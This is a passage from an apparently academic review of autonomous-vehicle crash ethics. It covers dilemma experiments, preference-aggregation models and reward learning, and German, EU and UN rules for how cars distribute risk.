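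### When nobody knows who will die

The Moral Machine's scenarios state with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, and critics suspect that people judge risks of death differently from certain deaths. Krügel's doctoral dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), describes three experiments with 1,011 Americans that tested whether they do.

The experiments began with the standard trolley problem, in which 92% of participants wanted to divert the trolley from five people to one. When the five had a 1% chance of escape, support was 91%. It fell gradually as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, ending at 49%.

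Krügel emphasises that half the participants would still endanger the single person, although the five would probably escape. But a utilitarian would expect this too, because five people with a 20% chance of dying amount to one expected death (5 × 0.2), the same as diverting the trolley. Someone who minimises expected deaths therefore has no reason to prefer either option.

The pattern of answers was almost identical when the scenario involved small risks instead of near-certain deaths. In this version, an empty self-driving car had to pass between five road workers and one. The chance of an accident was 1% on the single worker's side and between 0.2% and 1% on the side with five.

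Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, moved further away from asking people to choose victims. They showed people in Germany a self-driving car between two other road users and let them move it sideways to any of 99 positions. The closer the car was to a road user, the more likely it was to hit them. Participants learned that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. A collision was least likely in the middle position, so someone who cared only about avoiding crashes would leave the car there.

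On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, but not very far. In a regression, the distance to the fuller vehicle grew by about 2.3 positions for each additional person when the other vehicle held one person. With five people in one vehicle and one in the other, the shift is therefore about nine of the roughly 49 positions between the middle and either edge. The shift was smaller when the fuller vehicle was on the right. The researchers suspect this is because German drivers must clear a lane for emergency vehicles in heavy traffic.

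The results were similar when participants imagined sitting in the self-driving car. The shift was then about 2.0 positions per additional passenger, even though every move away from the middle made their own death more likely. Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma may be less severe when people face risks instead of certain death.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, which is closer to Bonnefon and colleagues' question about morality than to their question about buying. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants also approved of sacrificing themselves, and became reluctant only when they thought about which car to own. Krügel and Uhl did not ask about ownership. Their participants knew only that a collision was very unlikely, so the answers do not show how much extra danger they would accept.

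The answers also don't show that people put others first. Someone who counts all lives equally should move the car less when they are inside it. Hitting the fuller vehicle would then kill six people instead of five, and hitting the other would kill two instead of one, so the ratio of deaths falls from 5:1 to 3:1. The drop from 2.3 to 2.0 is in the expected direction, but it is too small to distinguish from chance.

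The survey began with a representative sample, but only the 1,807 of 4,104 people (44%) who answered both comprehension questions correctly could complete it. People who understand a diagram about collision probabilities may also think about risk differently from those who do not. Those who remained did seem to understand the task. In a follow-up, 51 of them had to find the safest position for themselves, and their average answer was almost exactly the middle.

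Cyclists received slightly more room than a car with one person in it, although a collision would have been equally fatal for both. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the work to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found no significant difference in how people treated cyclists. People in all eight countries considered both the probability and the severity of an accident, and their preferences were very similar. The Moral Machine found larger cultural differences, but it also covered age, sex and status, on which cultures may disagree more.

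### Deciding at the wheel

Questionnaires give people time to think and represent the victims with words or icons, while simulators show a road and require the participant to act. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) used virtual-reality headsets to make 189 people the drivers of a car moving at 36 km/h. Human figures appeared out of fog in both lanes, and participants had four seconds to choose a lane.

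When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, at most 12 of the 189 participants hit the larger group. Most also spared children rather than adults, and adults rather than the elderly. They did not protect a kneeling adult, who was as short as a child, to the same degree, so size alone cannot explain why they spared children.

Most participants even drove onto the pavement and hit one person there to save a group on the road. This choice would break a duty not to move danger onto an uninvolved person. Faulhaber and her co-authors had expected the pavement to affect participants' choices more.

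In another part of the experiment, drivers could save a group of two to seven people by driving off a cliff. About half did so even for the smallest groups, and the share rose most noticeably between groups of four and five. Some participants said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone. They may have been weighing injuries to the group against their own certain death, rather than one life against several as the researchers intended.

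Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, reviewed 29 papers and found a general tendency to minimise harm. These papers provide less evidence than 29 independent studies would. For example, Pucci and Gagliardi count *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* as a separate driving study of 189 people, but it probably describes the same participants as Faulhaber and colleagues, who mention a companion paper from their student project.

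People sometimes act differently in virtual reality than they say they would in a questionnaire, depending on the dilemma. In one experiment in the review, 63% pushed a person off a virtual footbridge to save others, while only 10% said in a questionnaire that they would. For the standard trolley problem, the difference was small (82% against 77%). A driving study that compared text with virtual reality also found little difference. This suggests that questionnaires are a reasonable guide to how people would steer in a simulator, though neither method involves real danger.

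Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) found in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* that a simple model with a fixed value for each kind of obstacle predicted drivers' choices well when they had enough time. Drivers' choices became less consistent when they had to decide quickly.

In another experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi describe, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Only 43% of those who had to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one spared the larger group, far fewer than in Faulhaber and colleagues' simulator, where people had four seconds. But even when the alternative was an empty lane, only 62.5% avoided the five pedestrians, so the low figure does not show that people stop caring about numbers under pressure. Eye-tracking showed that drivers looked to the sides less often in the critical moments, so many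 probably did not notice the empty lane.

Results on self-sacrifice are inconsistent. One study in the review gave 60 people either 5 or 30 seconds to choose between their own life and a pedestrian's, and those with less time sacrificed themselves more often. In a study of 15 people, nobody chose to sacrifice themselves.

Sütfeld and colleagues think that ethical models for cars should match the decisions people make in the same context. That is a poor target in a two-second emergency, because a car that copied drivers would also copy their failure to look sideways. People also may not want a car to act as they would. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, cite evidence that people sometimes judge humans and AI systems differently in the same situation. In Bonnefon and colleagues' fifth survey, participants considered self-sacrifice about equally moral for a human driver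 and an algorithm, but were more willing to legally require it of the algorithm.

Almost all of this research concerns life-and-death situations. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) studied how professional ethicists and members of the public judge driving in everyday traffic. The driver's character influenced their judgements more consistently than whether the driver obeyed the rules or caused a collision. The influence of all three factors depended on whether participants read a description or watched a simulation. For an automated car, driving style would take the place of character.

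### Which preferences hold up

The preference for saving more people is the most stable finding. It appears when people are forced to choose, when they could choose equal treatment instead, when they decide about small risks, and when they have four seconds to act in a simulator. Its strength varies between cultures. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports research in which people in all 42 countries studied ranked three kinds of trolley problem in the same order, but people in Eastern countries found it less acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several.

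Studies consistently find that people who have to choose usually spare the young, but whether people want a car to do the same depends on the question asked. Preferences about sex and status mostly disappear when people can reject such distinctions, so a designer who used only the forced choices would give the car preferences that most of the public does not want. The least certain finding is how willing people are to risk their own lives, because this differs between what they approve of morally, what they would buy and what they do in a simulator.

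The most stable preference, saving more people, does not settle the three-trajectory example, because each trajectory mainly endangers one person (the pedestrian, the cyclist or the occupant). If the pedestrian crossed illegally, the preference for law-abiding people would favour braking in the lane, but only a narrow majority supported that preference in Bigman and Gray's second study. Choosing the barrier would put the occupant at risk, which people tend to approve of in principle but avoid when they choose a car for themselves.

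## Turning people's choices into a decision rule

A planner has to score situations that no survey included, so researchers fit statistical models to people's choices between pairs of options. The models estimate how much weight people give to each feature of an outcome, and a planner can apply those weights to new cases.

### From choices to weights

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score s and assumes that people choose option C over option B with probability

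P(C over B) = e^(s_C) / (e^(s_C) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_C − s_B))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, people split evenly between B and C. If C scores 1 point higher, 73% choose it, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88% do. Researchers invert the formula to calculate the difference from people's choices, taking the natural logarithm of the number who chose C divided by the number who chose B. If 100 people compare trajectories B and C from the three-trajectory example and 60 choose C, the barrier, then C scores ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 points higher than B.

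A score for C says nothing about a fourth trajectory. The multinomial logit model solves this by building each score from features:

V(u) = Σ β_k x_k(u), with P(u) = e^(V(u)) / Σ e^(V(v)),

where x_k(u) is the amount of feature k in option u, β_k is its weight, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Suppose people care about two features, the total risk (with weight −a) and the risk to the uninvolved cyclist (with weight −b), and that 70 of 100 people prefer C to A and 60 of 100 prefer C to B. Neither A nor C endangers the cyclist, so the preference for C over A must come from its total risk, which is 0.089 lower. That gives 0.089a = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85, so a is about 9.5. B has 0.025 less total risk than C but 0.180 more risk to the cyclist, so 0.180b − 0.025a = ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41, and b is about 3.6. These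 invented respondents therefore count the cyclist's risk about 1.38 times as heavily as anyone else's. The model also predicts that 39 of 100 people would prefer A to B. If 60 of 100 preferred A, the model would be leaving out something they care about, perhaps staying in the lane.

Real studies have far more choices than weights, so no set of weights fits every choice. Researchers therefore use software to find the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

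The scores measure how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much better it is. If 99 of 100 people prefer a crash that dents one door to a crash that dents two, the difference in score is ln 99 ≈ 4.6, about 11 times the difference between B and C. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, make this objection to a system for allocating donor kidneys. A 0.9 probability that people favour a young patient over an old one does not mean that the young patient's life has nine times the value. This does not matter if a planner only picks the option with the highest score, but it does if the planner multiplies the score by a probability or adds it to a comfort term, because the size of the score then affects the result.

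Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, in *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, use Bradley–Terry scores for a different purpose. They take Moral Machine choices between a smaller and a larger group, and treat the strength of the preference for the larger group as a degree of belief in utilitarianism. But people who would save five instead of one need not be utilitarians. Foot, for example, thought the tram driver could steer towards the one man, but not for utilitarian reasons.

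### A model for every voter

Noothigattu and colleagues built a system that uses about 18 million Moral Machine choices by 1.3 million people. They intended it as a last resort, for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what to do.

The system first fits a separate set of weights to each voter's answers. It describes an outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 kinds of character, and how many in all. It assumes that the randomness in people's answers follows a bell curve, which gives results very similar to the logistic formula above. It then averages each weight across all voters. In an emergency, the car multiplies each available outcome's features by the average weights, adds up the results and picks the outcome with the highest total.

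No vote takes place at that moment, but the researchers prove that a vote would give the same answer. The proof covers every voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option lose because it gained support, which includes most familiar rules. However, the voters in the proof are imaginary people who all share the average weights and differ only by random noise. The averaging has already removed any real disagreement, such as that between people who would always save passengers and people who would always save pedestrians.

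The researchers compared the averaged model's choices with a points-based vote among the individual models in 3,000 test cases, to check how much averaging changes the outcome. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore changed few decisions, but the test doesn't measure how accurate the individual models are. Each voter made only about 14 choices, too few to estimate 23 weights well. In the researchers' simulations, which had only ten features, models based on 30 choices per voter picked the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models based on 100 choices 92.4% of the time.

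Averaging also gives some voters more influence than others. The model treats inconsistent answers as noise, so a voter who wavers between considerations gets smaller weights than one who consistently follows a simple rule. Someone who always saves the passengers may therefore move the average more than someone who judges each case on its details.

The result is a weighted sum of facts about the victims, all of whom are certain to die. It cannot rank the three trajectories in the example because they differ in the probability and severity of harm. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also question whether gender and profession should affect who lives.

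### Augmented utilitarianism

In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) wanted to find weights for moral considerations as well as for kinds of victim. They start from augmented utilitarianism, which Aliman and Kester proposed in 2019. It keeps the utilitarian method of scoring the options and choosing the best, but the score can include blame and legality as well as harm. The weights come from society's judgements and change with them. The framework is not utilitarian in the usual sense, because the score can include whether the vehicle obeys traffic law, which is not part of anyone's welfare.

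The researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant made 24 choices between two actions, with the option of choosing neither. The descriptions of the actions covered six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had already lived, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm.

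No task offered a choice between mild and severe physical harm, because the researchers expected participants to avoid severe harm whatever else was at stake. Such answers would have revealed nothing about the other attributes. Their model therefore ranks options lexicographically. An option with mild harm always ranks above one with severe harm, and a weighted sum of the attributes decides only when both options fall into the same severity group. This rule is based on answers from a pilot study, and the main experiment did not measure the trade-off. The six attributes don't include the probability of harm or the number of victims, so the model leaves out the most stable preference in the surveys, which is to save more people.

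In the severe scenarios, a severe injury has a weight of 0.455 and a death −0.697. If two options differ only in this respect, the model predicts that 1 / (1 + e^(−1.152)) ≈ 76% of people will choose the injury. Blame has a larger effect. An option's score is 1.90 lower if the victim is blameless for the danger than if the victim is fully responsible. A severe injury to a blameless person therefore scores 0.455 − 1.90 = −1.445, below the −0.697 for the death of a fully responsible person. The model predicts that about 68% of people would choose the death.

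Participants might well reject that as a policy. All said a car should always consider physical harm, but only 15% said the same about responsibility, and many doubted being more to blame justifies a worse injury. The weights are also imprecise. Thirteen pairs of estimates in the severe model were so strongly correlated that the data could hardly separate them, and the researchers dropped or merged several attribute levels before testing the model's predictions.

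The simplified models predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranked rules tested on everyday traffic matched about 81% of choices, but those were majority choices, which are easier to predict than individual ones. Agreement among participants in the Dutch study was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so no single set of weights could have predicted everyone's answers. Gros and colleagues suggest fitting separate models to groups of like-minded people, but that would not settle which group's model a car should use. They present the study as a proof of concept and plan to show people the model's decisions and reasons in simulations, then revise the model based on their feedback.

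### Two raters and a learned reward

*The Ethical Decision Head* replaces the list of attributes with a neural network. Raters chose the more ethically appropriate trajectory from each pair. The network learned to assign rewards to actions so that the Bradley–Terry formula reproduced the raters' choices. A driving policy then learned by trial and error from a reward that weighted the network's output at 0.7 and fixed safety terms at 0.3. In each of 200 written scenarios, the policy could keep its course, swerve left or swerve right.

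The researchers compared the policy's choices with a "utilitarian" label, the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The policy matched the label in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they trained on the fixed reward alone, without human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties and that the policy faithfully learned this preference.

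The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The trained policy never swerved left, although left was the labelled action in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice does not obviously explain avoiding one side of the road. The paper also reports that the learned reward levelled off while performance on the label kept falling, which suggests that the network had fitted noise in the ratings. Part of the gap may therefore come from the training rather than the raters' morals. The label is also not quite utilitarian, because it counts pedestrians but not the car's passengers.

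There were also only two raters. If only one person in three favoured self-sacrifice, two people chosen at random would both favour it one time in nine. The researchers accept that their findings may not apply beyond this pair. With so few raters, the network also cannot distinguish a widely shared judgement from a personal quirk.

For a second policy, labelled "Kantian", the correct answer in all 200 scenarios was to keep the vehicle on its course, so a program that ignored the scenario would get a perfect score. The researchers use this policy only to check that the training works, and do not claim that it learned any ethics.

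### Waymo's ratings of trajectories

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, collects ratings from trained experts instead of moral choices from the public. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of 4,021 recorded scenes with rare events, such as a scooter falling over in front of the car. For each scene they label, raters find the moment when the car has to react and select three possible five-second trajectories, at least one of which must be appropriate.

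Raters score each trajectory from 0 to 10. Each trajectory starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Raters can deduct more if a trajectory has several faults.

Under these deductions, a safety problem loses a trajectory as many points as a breach of traffic law, or as needless braking and poor progress together. If raters applied the deductions literally, a trajectory whose only fault was a collision would score 8, although Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. Many of the lowest-ranked trajectories did score below 6, so raters must have found several faults in them or used their discretion. How much lower a crash scores than a hesitation therefore depends largely on the raters' judgement.

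The rater feedback score compares a planner's trajectory with the three rated ones, three and five seconds ahead. For each rated trajectory, it is

s · 0.1^(max(d − 1, 0)), where d = max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat).

Here s is the raters' score, Δ_long and Δ_lat are the distances between the two trajectories along the road and sideways, and τ_long and τ_lat are the tolerances. At speeds of 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 4 m along the road and 1 m sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m after five. They shrink to half these values at very low speeds. The planner's score at each time is its best result against the three rated trajectories. The final score is the average of the two, with a minimum of 4.

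Suppose a fast-moving car stays 1.5 m to one side of a trajectory rated 10 and far from the other two. At three seconds, d is 1.5 and the car scores 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.2. At five seconds, it is within the tolerance and scores 10. Its final score is the average of the two, about 6.6.

Ratings can reward a sensible swerve partly off the road, which NAVSIM would score as zero. But the formula measures closeness to approved trajectories and does not check for collisions. A fast car could pass a cyclist almost a metre closer than the raters' preferred trajectory and still get full marks, though that difference can easily be enough to cause a collision. A harmless wrong turn and a fatal crash also both get the minimum score of 4 if neither resembles a well-rated trajectory.

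Since every labelled scene has an acceptable trajectory, the ratings provide little information about situations where a crash is unavoidable, but they can still influence how planners behave in those situations. One entry, Poutine, used the rater feedback score as its training reward and scored 7.99, the highest of the methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail.

### What raters believe about the car

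All these methods assume that people's choices reveal how good they think the outcomes are. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) shows that choices also depend on what raters think the machine can do. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the short road. If the car learns that preference but drives less than perfectly, it may go over the edge.

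The researchers' version of the preference formula scores each action by how well things would go if the machine then behaved as the rater expects. In an experiment, they changed human raters' beliefs about the machine's ability, which produced a statistically significant change in the raters' preferences. They argue that raters should judge actions with the machine's likely ability after training in mind, because assuming perfect behaviour often leads to worse results.

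The same error could affect the three-trajectory example. A rater who believes the car can steer very precisely might put the chance of hitting the cyclist in B at 0.1 instead of 0.3. B's total risk would then appear to be 0.09 instead of 0.210, and B would look far better than the barrier, even to a rater with the same values as someone who chose C. Showing raters the probabilities would reduce this problem, but their answers would then depend on the accuracy of the planner's estimates.

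### Majorities, minorities and strategic answers

Even accurate models of individual voters still have to be combined. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse the averaging method that Noothigattu and colleagues used. They imagine a population split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group sharing the same weights. They represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, so the two groups disagree more often the wider the angle between their arrows.

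If everyone answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of the disputed cases than its share of the population. In this model, a minority that makes up 30% of the population wins about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree in half of all cases, and about 13% if they disagree in five-sixths of them. A minority therefore loses influence as its views move further from the majority's. It would do even worse under a majority vote on each case, because it would win no disputes.

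People can also answer strategically. If the minority's arrow points at a right angle to the majority's, the majority can report weights tilted about 25 degrees away from the minority's. This cancels the minority's sideways pull, so the average matches what the majority really wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this. Whenever there is a stable outcome, meaning neither group could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups have nearly opposite views and are close in size, no stable outcome exists.

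Strategic answers were unlikely on the Moral Machine website because visitors had little reason to think they were programming a car. The risk would be greater if a government announced that a survey would set the weights, because a motoring organisation could then tell its members how to answer. The model assumes that each group knows the other's position, which is more realistic for an organised campaign than for individual visitors.

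Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate, but in the two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Using the weights of one randomly chosen person encourages honesty and gives the minority its proportional share on average, but few people would want one stranger's views to govern how every car behaves in an emergency.

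*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding which options are acceptable before choosing one. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones they consent to. An option can be rejected because too few people consent to it, because it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or because a clearly better option exists.

Their preferred way to protect minorities depends on how popular an option is. A group can block an option if none of its members consents to it and

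|S| / s_c > 1 − μ,

where |S| is the size of the group, s_c is the number of voters who consent to the option, and μ is the share of all options that every member of the group ranks above it. Suppose 100 people vote on policies for cars, and 20 cyclists object to a policy that the other 80 accept. The left side is 20/80 = 0.25, so the cyclists can block the policy if they all prefer more than three-quarters of the alternatives. If 40 people object and 60 accept, preferring just over a third of the alternatives is enough. A majority can block anything it rejects. In general, s voters out of n can be sure of blocking a share s/(n − s) of the options, up to half of the electorate.

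Dong and colleagues tested the method on weights learned from 137 Moral Machine voters, in 60 trials of 100 randomly generated policies each. Every trial contained at least one policy that counted as acceptable to all 137 voters. This is limited evidence of real consent, because the researchers didn't ask the voters what they would accept. They inferred it from the learned weights, for instance by assuming that each voter accepts a certain share of the top-ranked policies.

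The method assumes honest answers, so a group could try to gain extra veto power by pretending to object. It can also reject every option. That would be acceptable for a regulator reviewing policies, who could ask for new ones, but a car in an emergency has to take one of the options it has. The method is therefore better suited to deciding which cost functions manufacturers may use than to choosing between A, B and C on the road.

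### Do preferences give moral reasons?

Even a perfect measurement of public preferences would not show that a car should follow them. If 60 of 100 people would send the car into the barrier, concluding that it ought to go there requires a further premise, such as that cars should do what most people prefer.

Preference utilitarianism offers a rule for turning people's preferences into decisions, but preference-based scoring systems do not follow it because they ignore how much each respondent has at stake. Most respondents' answers are also opinions about what should happen to strangers rather than wishes about their own lives.

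Another possibility is that public opinion is evidence of what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that ethicists have failed to agree on principles for centuries, so an approximation that society accepts may be the best available. They also cite the suggestion that combining many people's views cancels out individual moral mistakes. Combining views removes random errors, but it also makes shared errors more certain to prevail. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how strong these effects can be. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%.

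Some shared errors are easy to recognise, such as Moral Machine visitors sparing executives more often than homeless people. Collecting a million more answers of the same kind would only measure that bias more precisely. Harsanyi was a preference utilitarian, but he excluded preferences that arise from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected more generally to counting what he called external preferences, which concern what other people should get. If those count, someone whom many others despise gets less protection, and people no longer have an equal say. Dworkin's objection, applied strictly, would exclude most Moral Machine answers, including unprejudiced ones.

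Anyone who filters out prejudice, for example by deciding that homelessness must not count, is relying on a moral principle that did not come from the survey. A critic can then ask why such principles should not settle everything. One answer is that principles can rule out some considerations without settling how to balance the rest. Noothigattu and colleagues favour a design of this kind, which applies ethical or legal principles to the cases they cover and uses the public's weights for the others.

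The public can also help choose the filter. In Bigman and Gray's study, almost everyone who had the option wanted cars to treat men and women equally. People agree less about other features. When Gros and colleagues asked which attributes a car should never consider, only 12% named the victim's age and 8% the victim's responsibility, while 30% would exclude none of the six. A filter based on public opinion would remove sex but might well keep age.

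An engineer can easily remove a feature from a weighted sum by setting its weight to zero. Removing one is harder in a neural network such as the one in *The Ethical Decision Head*, which has no single weight for each feature. The network could also learn to use clothing, location or another feature that correlates with the forbidden one.

Defenders of preference-based rules can appeal to democratic legitimacy without claiming that the public is right. Automated cars impose risks on everyone who uses the road, people disagree about how to distribute those risks, and some rule has to apply. On this view, a rule is legitimate if it respects the views of the people it affects, even if some of them think it is mistaken. Dong and colleagues base their proposal on this idea.

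The argument supports public involvement well, but it is weaker support for using survey weights directly. Visitors to a website do not represent the people at risk, hear opposing arguments or answer for the result. Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion between people with conflicting values as well as better voting methods. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project in Pittsburgh that asked a few dozen people involved in a food charity how to allocate donations. Many answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. A panel of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers could do something similar for cars, though its members would still have to be chosen fairly.

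Public acceptance is a more practical reason to follow preferences, since cars that people reject cannot make roads safer. But on this argument acceptance matters because it helps prevent harm, so it cannot justify a rule that causes more deaths than it prevents. Relying on acceptance also gives the most influence to the people whose refusal matters most to manufacturers, and those people are more likely to be buyers than pedestrians. A legislature has a stronger claim to set the rule, even if the rule contradicts the survey results, because pedestrians can also vote for its members.

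## What the law requires and what cars on the road have done

In 2021, Germany became the first country to pass a comprehensive law on driverless cars, and the law includes rules for unavoidable crashes. It forbids cars from acting on some of the preferences that surveys have found, but lets manufacturers choose among most of the moral frameworks.

### Germany's ethics code

The law grew out of a report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives appointed by the German transport minister. Its 20 rules aim first to have cars drive so defensively that dilemmas do not arise. If harm is unavoidable, human life comes first, and the software must accept damage to property or animals when that prevents injury to people. The Commission knew this could go wrong, for instance if the damaged property was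 a road tanker that then spilled its oil. It kept the rule because software could follow it and no car could yet predict such consequences.

In choices between people, Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and any "offsetting" of victims against one another. Programming a car to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", but people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

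It is hard to see how a car could reduce the number of injuries without offsetting victims against one another, and the report contains arguments both for reducing injuries and against offsetting. The argument against offsetting follows a 2006 judgment in which Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that sacrificing the innocent passengers would treat them as mere instruments. The argument for reducing injuries is based on a comparison between the software and compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify in advance but lowers everyone's risk. On this view, a car may minimise the number of victims if its programming reduces every road user's risk "in equal measure".

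The Commission's condition resembles Harsanyi's equal-chance argument but is stricter. Harsanyi's chooser is satisfied if the average risk falls. In the three-trajectory example, always choosing B (the swerve towards the cyclist) gives the lowest total risk but increases the danger to people who cycle everywhere. That policy would fail the Commission's condition unless cyclists gained just as much in other situations.

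The Commission then rejected the conclusion that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but added that a different decision might be right if several people were already in imminent danger. Its members could not agree on this point and asked for more research.

According to Rule 8, nobody can program a car to resolve a genuine dilemma in an ethically unquestionable way. One reason comes from criminal law. A human driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court might not find the driver culpable under the circumstances. Kirchmair (2023) explains in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that German lawyers discussed such cases long before Foot did. In 1915, the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop but can still steer, with people ahead and on both sides. Kohler concluded that the driver "certainly" did not deserve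 punishment. Kirchmair points out that excusing one person after a crash differs from deciding in advance how all cars should behave.

### Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act

The German Act requires every driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its purpose is to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account, and human life has the highest priority.
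- If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

The German government said no law could list every possible dilemma, so it preferred general limits on how manufacturers program their cars (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, Bundestag, 2021). Its bill gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics, as does *Germany* (Library of Congress, 2021), a summary of the finished Act.

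The Act leaves out two parts of the Commission's rule 9, the ban on offsetting victims and the protection of uninvolved people. It also does not require cars to save the greatest number. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars think the constitution already forbids offsetting lives because it makes human dignity inviolable. Eric Hilgendorf, who led the Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, regards killing one person to save many as unlawful, but also sees a duty to keep the number of deaths as low as possible.

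Kirchmair thinks the hijacked plane is a misleading model because shooting it down is certain to kill the passengers, while a car's swerve only changes probabilities. He argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid a car to minimise harm and may require it. The difference between certain and possible death matters in trajectory B, where the car has a 70% chance of missing the cyclist. But uncertainty cannot be a complete defence, since someone who fires a gun into a crowd also creates only a probability of death.

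German law treats life and bodily integrity as separate interests, so its priority for life is hard to reconcile with the Munich harm scale. Under that scale, a planner would expose a pedestrian to a 2% chance of death to spare a cyclist a 60% chance of a broken leg. An absolute priority for life would also be implausible, because the car would have to cause any number of broken legs to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. The Act sets no threshold below which a risk of death stops taking priority.

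In 2016, Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that a car that could be sure of saving one person should save the one inside it. Daimler, the parent company, then denied that it had decided in favour of occupants and said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. The remark prompted a rule about occupants in 2022. Kirchmair, who calls it a "Mercedes rule", reports that it is now part of the German decree on driverless cars. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not treat protecting those other people as less important.

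### European and worldwide rules

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published recommendations in 2020. It declined to prescribe a solution for every dilemma, partly because it might be difficult to make a car switch from reducing risk in general to handling a dilemma. The group wanted the public to help decide such cases.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 sets binding technical requirements for fully automated vehicles. As originally worded, it forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. It also says that the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. The European Commission (2026) has since amended parts of the regulation, including its definition of automated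 valet parking.

The regulation also covers ordinary driving, where a car must still give the highest priority to protecting human life but must also avoid disrupting traffic. The regulation therefore allows some trade-off between safety and traffic flow, without specifying how much. Vehicles must be free of "unreasonable" safety risks, and manufacturers define their own criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of crash data and the performance of careful human drivers.

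For comfort, the regulation limits vehicles that carry standing or unbelted passengers to a horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s² and a jerk of 5 m/s³ where no specific traffic rule applies. A vehicle may exceed both limits in an emergency, an exception that works like the switch in the Munich planner.

The first global regulations for fully automated driving are not yet in force. A UN forum of vehicle regulators approved them in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving) lists China, the European Union, Japan and the United States among the markets that endorsed them. Under a United Nations notification dated 30 July 2026, countries in the underlying treaty have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of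 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

A parallel proposal is meant for a separate treaty whose parties include the United States and China. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary in *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would have to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads, monitor them after release, and write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can drive safely. Requirements like these concern overall safety, so cars with very different rules for distributing harm could meet them.

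China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for research on automated driving in 2025. They are advisory and do not bind developers as the German Act does.

### What the rules exclude and what they leave open

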